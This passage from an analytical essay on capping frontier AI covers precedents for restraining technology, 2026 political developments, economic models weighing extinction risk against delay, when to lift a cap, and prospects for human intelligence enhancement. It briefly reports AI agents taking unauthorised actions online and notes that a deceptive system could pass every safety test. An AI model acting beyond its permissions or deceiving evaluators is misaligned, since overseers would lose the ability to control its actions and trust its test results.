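People have resisted human cloning for longer. In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and many countries then banned the cloning of people. In 2018, a Chinese team announced it had cloned monkeys, which suggests that human cloning is probably possible, but nobody has produced a verified human clone. This still fits Bostrom's conjecture, because the capability came closer even though nobody is known to have used it. Cloning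 a person would bring little profit and no military advantage, and the child would face serious medical risks. Genetic modification of embryos is under similar restrictions, though a Chinese scientist ignored them in 2018.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts lists technologies that people have held back from even though the temptation was greater, including nuclear power, geoengineering, genetically modified food and much medical research. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although she estimates that these bacteria kill 500,000 people a year. Her list shows that people don't always build whatever is useful. It doesn't show how often restraint succeeds, because she was looking for successes.

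Many of her cases also depended on decisions by separate countries. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while China kept building new ones. The closures did Germany no military harm, and the Germans who wanted to avoid a domestic accident got most of what they wanted. But a country that gave up superintelligence while China built one would still face most of the danger.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is the best precedent for a verified limit on something both superpowers wanted. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1987, destroyed 2,692 missiles and sent inspectors to each other's bases. Inspections ended in 2001, and the treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. The treaty shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks and keep a limit for three decades. However, both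 countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons to deter cheating, while a ban on superintelligence would leave neither side with a smaller superintelligence in reserve.

| Case | Profit from breaking the limit | Visibility of a violation | Military value | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | Low at the time | Low | Some | Held for seven months, then gave way to rules |
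| Biological weapons | Low | Low | Moderate | The Soviet Union cheated on a large scale |
| Human cloning | Low | High once a child is born | None | No verified case since 1997 |
| Streptococcus vaccine trials | Moderate | High | None | Held for about three decades |
| Nuclear power in Germany | High | High | Low | Held there, but not worldwide |
| Intermediate-range missiles | None | High | High | Held for three decades, then collapsed |
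| Frontier AI | Very high | High while training needs thousands of chips | High | No limit yet |

Frontier AI combines high profit with high military value, and none of the successful cases did. The main advantage of an AI limit over the Biological Weapons Convention is that violations would be easier to detect, but better algorithms would erode that advantage. The record therefore supports a limit of ten or twenty years with serious inspections more than a permanent one.

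### Political will in December 2026

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. More than 100,000 people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A month later, the MIRI team still judged that there was no political will for its agreement.

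In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its new policy was not to pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This policy follows the logic of the race game, with companies as the players. But after the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI temporarily halted some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic did the same after its own agents took unauthorised action on the internet.

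In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. In a second essay in November, he called for laws on risk assessment, testing, outside evaluators inside companies, and the speed of development. But he still calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because of AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would get ahead.

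One proposal from Anthropic's CEO is that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If each generation of models took six months, an extra 90 days would slow the pace by about a third. Safety researchers would have more time, but the models would still eventually pass any given ceiling. Casar, the sponsor of the House bill, replied that AI too powerful for people to control should be illegal.

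*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed the main training run of its next model until at least January. The company says the delay will last at least six weeks and is meant to improve security and alignment. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's blog post on techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start. It also notes that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, and that its new products came out as usual. The delay may well be real, but competitors cannot check it, so they have little reason to copy it.

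OpenAI has the same problem. On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, it published *People must remain in control of the future*, which says that OpenAI paused in September without knowing what standards its rivals were following. The statement also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so one of the companies that a capability limit would restrain has endorsed the idea in principle. But OpenAI wants the limits to change over time, and it also says that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

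Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, and that the industry should not treat superintelligence as inevitable. Fithian, who helped design the hardwired pause, replied that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should require it to. According to Common Dreams, Fithian wants the United States to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate with China to make the halt international. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein says instead that there is no risk of superintelligence and that the danger is the people who control today's AI.

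Democrats will take control of Congress in January and could pass stricter rules with some Republican support, but President Trump opposes anything that might hold the industry back, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord he signed in September with the heads of the largest AI companies relies mainly on voluntary measures such as safety audits. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) records that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared at the United Nations that month that AI must stay under human control, but Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

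Trump has been more willing to negotiate directly with China. In September, Berkowitz reported that the two countries had agreed to begin regular talks and to alert each other to serious AI incidents (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But he also said they would keep competing (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

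At the Shenzhen meeting, President Xi Jinping said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, however, the US government had issued its new restrictions on China's use of overseas chips, and China objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the chip dispute as unresolved and says the leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

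An incident channel could be a first step towards verification, although it depends on each government reporting its own failures. Neither government has publicly proposed a ceiling on capability. In the race game, both countries prefer a joint halt to a race, but Trump's statements suggest that he prefers a race he expects the United States to win. If so, inspections could not produce a halt, because one side would not want it.

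Trump's term runs until January 2029. If algorithms keep improving by 3× to 6× a year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP will by then achieve what takes 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. If he doesn't change his mind, his successor would have to set the limit at least ten times lower to get the same protection as a limit set today.

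## What the limit costs and when to lift it

About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026), and a superintelligence might learn to cure most of what kills them. That is roughly 62 million deaths a year, so a limit that delayed the cures by ten years could lead to hundreds of millions of deaths. The actual toll would be lower, because doctors would still have to test new treatments and get them to patients. If the superintelligence killed everyone, the delay would have caused no extra deaths.

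Society would also give up growth. If AI raised growth from 2 per cent a year to 10, people would be about 2.6 times as rich after ten years as they are now, instead of 1.2 times. Bostrom also expects an aligned superintelligence to help people avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would forgo useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

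### Accumulating and one-off risks

A limit that delays superintelligence prolongs every danger that a superintelligence could have removed. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs those dangers against the danger of building one. Bostrom introduced the distinction between state risks, which accumulate for as long as a situation lasts, and step risks, which people take once, in moving from one situation to another. Nuclear war is a state risk in a world with nuclear weapons, and creating the first superintelligence is a step risk.

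A hiker caught in a storm beside a damaged bridge faces both. Every hour in the cold adds danger, while the bridge is dangerous only during the crossing. Waiting makes sense only while somebody is repairing the bridge and each hour of repairs removes at least as much danger as an hour of cold adds.

The same rule applies to superintelligence if survival is all that matters. Suppose building one today carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction, safety research reduces this risk by a fixed percentage each year, and success would end the accumulating risks. The table shows how long people should wait.

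| Accumulating risk of extinction | One-off risk falls by 10% a year | One-off risk falls by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 29 years, until the one-off risk is 0.9% | 79 years, until it is 9% |
| 1% a year | 8 years, until it is 8.7% | No wait |

Waiting 29 years cuts the total risk from 20 per cent to just under 4 if the accumulating risk is low and research is fast, but waiting makes extinction more likely if the accumulating risk is high and research is slow.

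Nobody knows how large these risks are, and a capability limit would change them. It would prevent some new AI weapons, but the agreement might collapse or turn into a tyranny, and that risk accumulates over time. Binder calls any estimate very speculative, but was surprised by how easily a one-off risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people should accept an even larger one-off risk, because their own risk of dying of old age also accumulates.

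### Jones's model

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones calculates how much extinction risk is worth taking for faster growth. In his simple model, AI makes consumption per person, c, grow at a rate g of 10 per cent a year, but each year of using AI carries a chance δ of killing everyone. Society chooses T, the number of years to use it. If consumption starts at 1, it ends at e^(gT), and the chance of surviving is e^(−δT).

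The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value and therefore how averse people are to risk. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being has an upper limit.

Jones writes v(c) for the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v(c) is now about 6. Another year of AI brings a gain of g and an expected loss of δ × v(c), so society should keep using the AI until v(c) rises to g ÷ δ. v(c) rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money.

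If δ is 1 per cent, g ÷ δ is 10, so v has to rise from 6 to 10. When γ is 1, v equals 6 + ln c, and it reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 33 per cent. When γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, and it reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57 per cent. That takes four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. When γ is 3, society should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2 per cent.

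If δ is 2 per cent instead, g ÷ δ is only 5. Life is already worth more than that, so society should not use the AI at all, whatever its aversion to risk. Jones says he made up both values of δ. Changing δ by one percentage point, a difference no expert could measure, reduces the recommended use of AI from 40 years to zero.

Jones's richer model replaces the yearly danger with a one-time risk when society adopts the AI, and lets the AI lengthen lives. It assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − U₀ ÷ U₁, where U₀ is total well-being without AI and U₁ is total well-being if the AI succeeds. The table shows this risk for AI that brings 10 per cent growth and for AI that immediately brings infinite consumption.

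| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

People with a γ of 2 or 3 would take very little risk for money, even an infinite amount, because extra consumption soon stops making them much better off. Extra years of life don't lose their value like this. Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, so with a death rate of 1 per cent the two rates add up to 0.02, and a life is worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50, years of well-being. Halving the death rate makes it worth 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67. Someone offered 67 in place of 50 should accept up to a 25 per cent chance of getting nothing, and faster growth raises that limit slightly.

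In the model, caring more about the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether the AI lengthens lives. With a γ of 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 per cent to 3.1 per cent if lifespans stay the same, since extinction would destroy more. If the AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 per cent, because every future generation would live longer. But the 91 per cent figure assumes that the death rate would never fall without the AI. If ordinary medicine would halve it within a century, most future generations would live longer anyway.

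The model also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Jones notes that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risks. He also leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to include this possibility. Houlden later corrected an error in the code, after which the best pause was longer than zero in some cases.

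### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because everyone now alive will die without superintelligence. His paper counts only the interests of people who already exist.

He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below 97 per cent is worth taking. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

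This calculation compares only launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Bostrom also works out how long people should wait if safety research reduces the risk each year. The table gives some of his results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, arranged by the size of the risk from launching today.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
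| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The waits are short because Bostrom counts ordinary death, at 2.5 per cent a year, as the risk of waiting. If research cuts the danger from AI by 10 per cent a year, he would launch once the chance of killing everyone had fallen to about 19 per cent. By the same calculation, someone concerned only with the survival of the species, who put the risk of extinction while waiting at 0.1 per cent a year, would hold off until that chance had fallen to 0.9 per cent.

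Bostrom then lets the speed of safety research vary over time in his model. He expects it to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system, and to slow down once they have solved the easier problems. In many versions of this model, the best plan is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best launch date also depends on a person's age and health. An old or very ill person has little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy child could wait decades for a safer one.

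Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today, and that some versions of the model favour an immediate launch even at a 95 per cent risk of doom. Bostrom made the opposite case in 2003, arguing that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk, because so many people could live in the future. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he told critics he would not argue that the paper's perspective is the correct one, or the one he would endorse all things considered.

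*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* defends a similar view. It disputes the claim that the risk of extinction outweighs ordinary benefits so heavily that AI policy has to be analysed differently from other policies. But a government doesn't have to value trillions of future people to reject a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone. Its citizens only have to want their children, their country and their culture to outlast them.

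### Getting the benefits another way

Advocates of a limit reply that people can have much of the benefit without superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre says that physics already has physicists, who need better tools rather than an AI physicist. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They would put more effort into gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow medical AI. They also recommend preserving the brains of people who die in the meantime, in the hope that later medicine could revive them. Nobody has yet revived a preserved human brain, so this proposal is much more speculative than the others.

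The acceptable risk in Jones's richer model depends heavily on this reply. With a γ of 2, AI that brings 10 per cent growth and halves the death rate is worth a 29 per cent risk of extinction. If ordinary research would halve the death rate just as soon, the AI would add only the extra growth, and the acceptable risk would fall to about 4 per cent. Bostrom similarly concedes that if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, a 50-year delay would expose them to no more risk of death than a delay of less than ten years does now.

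Such a breakthrough is not guaranteed, and Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach patients worldwide. But the same obstacles would slow the cures that a superintelligence discovered, which also weakens the case for hurrying.

A strict limit could also hinder narrow AI. In 2024, EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3, a model that designs proteins, with slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The MIRI team's ban would cover a similar model today unless negotiators made an exception. Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher and would easily allow it. If advocates want medicine to advance under a limit, they should want exceptions for biological models that cannot act as general agents, although some of those models could help to design a pathogen.

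### When to lift the limit

A permanent ban, such as the one in Sanders's bill, stays in force until legislators repeal it. Scher and colleagues propose a conditional halt, which would last until developers can build superintelligence safely. They describe the condition in one place as solving the critical alignment challenges, and in another as development being able to proceed without the risks of misalignment, geopolitical instability and misuse. The second version is much harder to satisfy, because a perfectly aligned superintelligence could still start a war if its owner wanted one.

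Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares favour a treaty of unlimited duration. But they also say it would be a great tragedy if people never created minds smarter than their own, and they hope that people with enhanced intelligence would help make creating such minds safe.

The agreement's Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would probably decide when to lift the limit. Whichever country expected to win a renewed race would have a reason to declare the conditions met, and the other would have a reason to disagree. Scientists could advise the council, but Scher and colleagues reject ordinary regulation partly because no regulator or international standards body knows how to align advanced AI. Some such body would have to judge whether a proposed solution worked. This is easier than finding a solution, but the council would rely on that judgment, and a mistake could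 kill everyone.

Testing would be of limited help, because it takes many tests to show that a risk is low. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a risk r of causing a catastrophe fails each safety test with probability r. A system with a 20 per cent risk would pass 13 tests in a row more than one time in twenty, so the council would need 14 straight passes to be fairly confident that the risk was below 20 per cent. To be equally confident that it was below 1 per cent, the council would need about 300, and the tests would have to be independent. A deceptive system might pass them all.

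The council would also lack the best evidence. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have an AGI to study, but the MIRI team's agreement is meant to stop development before anyone builds one. Researchers could work on existing models and on theory, but they might never become confident about a kind of system nobody had built. If so, the council would have to accept some uncertainty or keep the limit for ever.

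A temporary limit could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Whenever the date for lifting the limit arrived, officials could find a reason to wait a little longer, especially if most of them were healthy and had decades to live. A worldwide agreement would also leave no competitors to catch up, which is what ends a pause by a single company.

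The limit's chance of ending therefore depends on the rules for renewal. Suppose that at each review each country is equally likely, independently of the other, to favour keeping the limit or lifting it. If both must agree to lift it, it has a one-in-four chance of ending at each review. If it expires unless both agree to renew it, the chance is three in four. Requiring agreement to lift the limit makes a premature race less likely but a permanent limit more likely. The MIRI team fears the race more, so it should prefer a limit without an expiry date, but its proposal could still require the council to publish its tests and explain each decision to keep the limit.

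Lifting the limit all at once would be dangerous even if the conditions were met. If training efficiency would normally improve 3× a year and a research ban halved that pace, the same chips would still be about 59,000 times as effective after 20 years. Bostrom warns that a sudden release of this progress could be riskier than steady development. The council could instead raise the training threshold in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and test the resulting models before each further increase. It would then learn from systems slightly more capable than the ones it already understood, and could stop if they behaved badly.

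### Permanent stagnation

Bostrom has long counted permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never achieves most of its potential, as a form of existential catastrophe. On this view, most of the value people could create lies in the distant future, and much of it depends on abilities that human minds may never have. A permanent limit on intelligence would destroy that value as surely as extinction would.

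Whether keeping the limit permanently would be a catastrophe depends on how one measures lost potential. Suppose people kept it and lived well until Earth became uninhabitable, in about a billion years. At ten billion births a century, about 10¹⁷ more people would live good lives. A civilisation of superintelligent minds spread across the galaxy might contain far more value than that. If so, and if a catastrophe is the loss of most of what was possible, keeping the limit would be one, even if nobody noticed anything wrong.

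People who think a human-level civilisation can be good enough reject that comparison. They judge a future by how its inhabitants live, and do not treat an unbuilt galactic civilisation as a victim. Aguirre's practical argument supports them: people using controllable AI tools could get almost everything they want. Science would continue under a ceiling, and people might still cure most diseases and settle other planets, though more slowly. Aguirre himself proposes closing the gates "at least for a while", so accepting this argument does not commit him to a permanent ceiling.

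The disagreement affects how much risk of the limit becoming permanent a society should accept. Suppose a limit removes a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and leave aside its other drawbacks. If permanent stagnation is as bad as extinction, the limit is worth having only if its chance of becoming permanent is below 10 per cent. If stagnation is less than a tenth as bad, the limit is worth having even if it is certain to be permanent.

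An ordinary treaty is much more likely to end too early than to last for ever, since either superpower could leave it and better algorithms would steadily weaken the limit. Bostrom's completion conjecture supports this. The limit could become permanent mainly under a world government that nobody could remove. A right to leave the agreement would therefore protect people against both tyranny and stagnation, but it would also make it easier for a government to restart the race.

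## How far and how fast human intelligence can be raised

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people with enhanced intelligence would help make superintelligence safe to build. A society that limits AI for this reason needs to know how much more intelligent those people could be and how soon they could start work. Nobody has shown that a drug, an implant or a genetic method can raise healthy people's intelligence by more than a few IQ points. The methods that might add 30 points or more are hypothetical, projected from genetics and from experiments on cells and animals. Most of them act on embryos, which would take 20 years or more to become working adults.

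### Drugs, training and schooling

Stimulants such as modafinil and methylphenidate improve healthy adults' scores on some tests of memory and attention by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, which would be 1.5 to 3 points on the IQ scale. The improvement wears off with the drug.

Brain training makes people better at the exercises they practise, but the improvement rarely carries over to anything else. In an experiment around 1980, a student who practised for more than 200 hours learned to repeat strings of about 80 digits, but he could still remember only about six letters at a time.

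When governments raise the school-leaving age, children who have to stay on score higher on IQ tests than slightly older children who could leave. Such comparisons suggest that each extra year of schooling adds roughly 1 to 5 IQ points. Treating iodine deficiency in pregnancy also prevents a loss of several points in the child. But rich countries already do both, and neither would make an adult scientist much more able.

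### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and parents can choose between them by polygenic score, a prediction that adds together many small genetic differences. A laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo, and the clinic implants the embryo with the best score. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a 2024 review, notes that IVF patients in some countries can already buy this screening for diseases. The first child chosen this way was born in 2020, so nobody can yet compare the predictions with outcomes in adulthood.

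The expected gain in IQ depends on two numbers. One is R², the share of the variance in IQ across the population that the score predicts causally. Expressed in IQ points, the scores of unrelated people have an SD of 15 × √R². The scores of embryos from the same couple have about half as much variance, because the embryos share the same two parents, so their SD is about 15 × √(R² ÷ 2).

The other number is n, the number of embryos. If i(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve, the best embryo will on average be i(n) SDs above the couple's average embryo. The expected gain is therefore:

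i(n) × 15 × √(R² ÷ 2)

For ten embryos, i(n) is 1.54. A score with an R² of 0.10 gives an SD among embryos of 3.35 points and a gain of about 5. With an R² of 0.5, the gain is about 11.5 points. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) gives the same figure for choosing the best of ten. A score with an R² of 0.5 would have to capture nearly all the simple genetic influences on intelligence, and no existing score comes close. The table gives the gain in IQ points for other cases.

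| Embryos | R² = 0.05 | R² = 0.10 | R² = 0.20 | R² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 15.4 | 24.3 |

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, tested the same reasoning on simulated embryos. They paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men at random, simulated offspring for each pair, and ranked the offspring with a score that predicted 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ. The best of ten scored about 3 IQ points above average and the best of five about 2.5. They estimated that 1,000 embryos would give only 1.7 times the gain from ten. That estimate relies on an approximation, and the exact values of i(n) give 2.1 times, but the gain still grows very slowly with the number of embryos.

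These are averages, and individual children would vary widely. For a couple of average IQ choosing among ten embryos with a better genetic score, one that predicts 15 per cent of the variance in IQ, Karavani and colleagues expect a child with an IQ of about 106. The 95 per cent range is 88 to 125, and the child has about a one-in-four chance of an IQ below 100. They also checked real outcomes for height, which genetic scores predict much better than IQ. In 28 large families whose children had grown up, the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only about a quarter of the families.

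IVF patients would usually gain less than the formula predicts, because the best embryo may not survive freezing or implant, and the clinic then has to use the second-best. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (Branwen, 2016) modelled these losses for two groups of patients. With the best polygenic score of the time, the predicted gain from ten embryos was about 3 IQ points, but the expected gains after these losses were 0.4 and 0.7 points.

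Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years. Better polygenic scores since then have not changed that conclusion.

### How well the scores work

An embryo-screening company has to rank siblings, as Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains, but researchers usually test genetic scores on unrelated people, where prediction is easier. If people in a prosperous region happen to share certain genetic variants, those variants will predict intelligence partly because of the region's schools. Parents who pass on variants linked to studying may also keep more books at home. Siblings share the same region and home, so these influences don't help predict which of them will be more intelligent.

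Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) tested polygenic scores in 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins from England and Wales. About half of the scores' power to predict cognitive and educational traits came from differences between families. That share was smaller for height and body mass.

How much this reduces the gain from embryo selection depends on whether the variance explained or the correlation is halved. If a score predicts 10 per cent of the variance in IQ among unrelated people and half of that is causal, the gain from selecting among ten embryos falls from 5.2 points to 3.6. If the correlation between score and IQ halves instead, the gain falls to 2.6.

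One commercial intelligence score loses much less predictive power between siblings, according to its developers. They tested it on 4,642 sibling pairs in UK Biobank, a large British health database. A one-SD difference in the score predicted a difference of 0.406 SD on a reasoning test between unrelated people and 0.355 SD between siblings. The sibling figure corresponds to an R² of 0.126, or a gain of 5.8 IQ points from selecting among ten embryos.

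The developers then corrected for measurement error in the test, which has only 13 questions. Luck and tiredness affect results on such a short test, so any predictor of ability looks weaker than it is. The correction raises the sibling figure to 0.456 and the gain to 7.4 points. This is reasonable in principle, because choosing an embryo affects ability rather than luck on the day, but it assumes that the predictor and the test measure the same underlying ability.

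Nobody outside the company can fully check the score, because the developers kept their method secret. One of the journal's three reviewers recommended rejecting the paper unless the developers disclosed the method, but the editors published the paper while conceding that outsiders could not verify its predictions. The developers found a similar pattern with a score built from public data. The Infinitesimal's sceptical analysis, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, calculates that choosing among ten embryos with even the best possible score of the usual kind would gain about 6 points. This is close to the company's uncorrected figure, so the two sides disagree by only a point or two.

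The scores also work less well for people without European ancestry, because most of the people in the underlying studies were of European descent. A score relies largely on markers that lie near the variants that affect the trait, and a marker that nearly always accompanies a variant in Europeans may not do so in other populations. The commercial score kept about 66 per cent of its effect in African Americans, which would reduce a gain of 7.4 points to about 5.

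Selecting for one trait can change others. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, by members of Karavani's team, points out that genetic tendencies towards higher IQ correlate with risks of anorexia and autism. The commercial developers looked for such side effects and found no substantial harm. Screening for several traits at once, however, would reduce the gain in each.

### Lab-grown eggs and repeated selection

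A typical IVF cycle yields about five usable embryos. If laboratories could grow eggs from skin or blood cells, a couple could choose among hundreds. Scientists have grown mouse eggs this way, and some of the eggs produced healthy pups.

The human results are far behind. In 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University moved the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs whose nuclei it had removed. It made and fertilised 82 eggs this way. About 9 per cent grew to the stage at which clinics usually implant embryos, but they had abnormal chromosomes. The team expected at least another decade of research before a clinical trial. The method also uses up a donated egg for every egg it makes, so it would not provide hundreds of eggs even if it worked.

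Plentiful eggs would allow selection among more embryos, but the gain would grow slowly with their number. With an R² of 0.20, roughly the company's corrected figure, selecting the best of 100 embryos would add 12 IQ points, and selecting the best of 1,000 would add about 15. The laboratory would also have to test every embryo, so the cost would rise much faster than the benefit.

Repeated selection could go further. A laboratory would start with embryos from many donors, pick the best, turn their cells into new eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and select again. Nobody would be born until the last round. Carl Shulman described the idea in 2009, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest it could compress many human generations into a few years or less. Five rounds would add about 36 IQ points with an R² of 0.20 and ten embryos for each choice, if every round worked as well as the first.

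Later rounds would probably work less well. Selection uses up genetic variation, so embryos become more alike. The score also comes from studies of ordinary people, and nobody knows whether it would still predict intelligence for combinations of variants that no living person has. Cells can also pick up mutations while they grow in a laboratory. An IQ of 200 has no clear meaning, since almost nobody scores that high.

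Branwen guesses that the first embryos from repeated selection could cost between $1 million and $100 million. The resulting children would come from many donors and bear little resemblance to the couple who raised them. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle remains making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. Researchers would have to do that reliably several times in a row, and nobody has yet done it even once in people.

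Cloning would need neither a genetic score nor repeated rounds of selection, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. Branwen estimates that a clone of one of the most able people alive might be 3 or 4 SDs above average, less than the donor, because part of the donor's advantage came from luck and upbringing.

### Editing embryos

Embryo selection can only choose among the variants the parents have. Germline editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, so it could in principle make many improvements at once. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui used it in 2018 to alter a single gene in twin girls, to try to make them immune to HIV.

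Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues calculated in *Heritable polygenic editing* (2025) how editing many variants might change the risk of common diseases. Changing the ten most important variants for type 2 diabetes would cut the lifetime risk from 10 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and ten such edits for coronary artery disease would cut it from 6 per cent to 0.1 per cent. For major depression, however, ten edits would reduce the risk only from 15 per cent to 9 per cent. Diabetes and heart disease have rare protective variants with large effects, which most people lack and editing could add.

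They did not model intelligence, which would probably be one of the harder cases because it depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. Visscher and colleagues put the effect of a typical variant at less than about 1 per cent of an SD, or 0.15 IQ points. Gaining 15 points would therefore take at least 100 correct changes. If each change had a 1 per cent chance of causing a harmful mutation elsewhere, 63 per cent of embryos with 100 changes would have at least one such mutation.

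Critics can object that the calculation treats every variant as a cause of disease, when geneticists have confirmed very few as causes. Most variants in a polygenic score are only markers. This matters little in embryo selection, because the marker and the cause are usually inherited together, but editing a marker alone achieves nothing. Visscher and colleagues calculated that if the two most important variants for coronary artery disease were not causes, the predicted fall in risk would shrink from about 32-fold to less than 10-fold.

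They also accept that a variant may affect several traits, so one that protects against a disease may raise the risk of another, and that very large changes might make an embryo unviable. They call the technique speculative, and think it might be about 30 years before it is possible to edit tens or hundreds of causal variants in an embryo. That estimate doesn't address whether the editing would be safe enough to use.

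### Changing adult brains

A method that worked in adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Doctors can already edit genes in some cells of living patients. Regulators in Britain and the United States have approved a treatment for sickle cell disease in which a laboratory edits a patient's blood stem cells and doctors return them to the body. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby's rare metabolic disease by editing a gene in his liver cells.

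The brain is much harder to reach. The blood-brain barrier keeps out most drugs and gene-editing tools, and editing would require hundreds of changes in billions of cells. The changes might also come too late, because some of the relevant genes probably act while the brain is growing. Adults have already lost many of the connections they had as children, and the remaining structure is more rigid.

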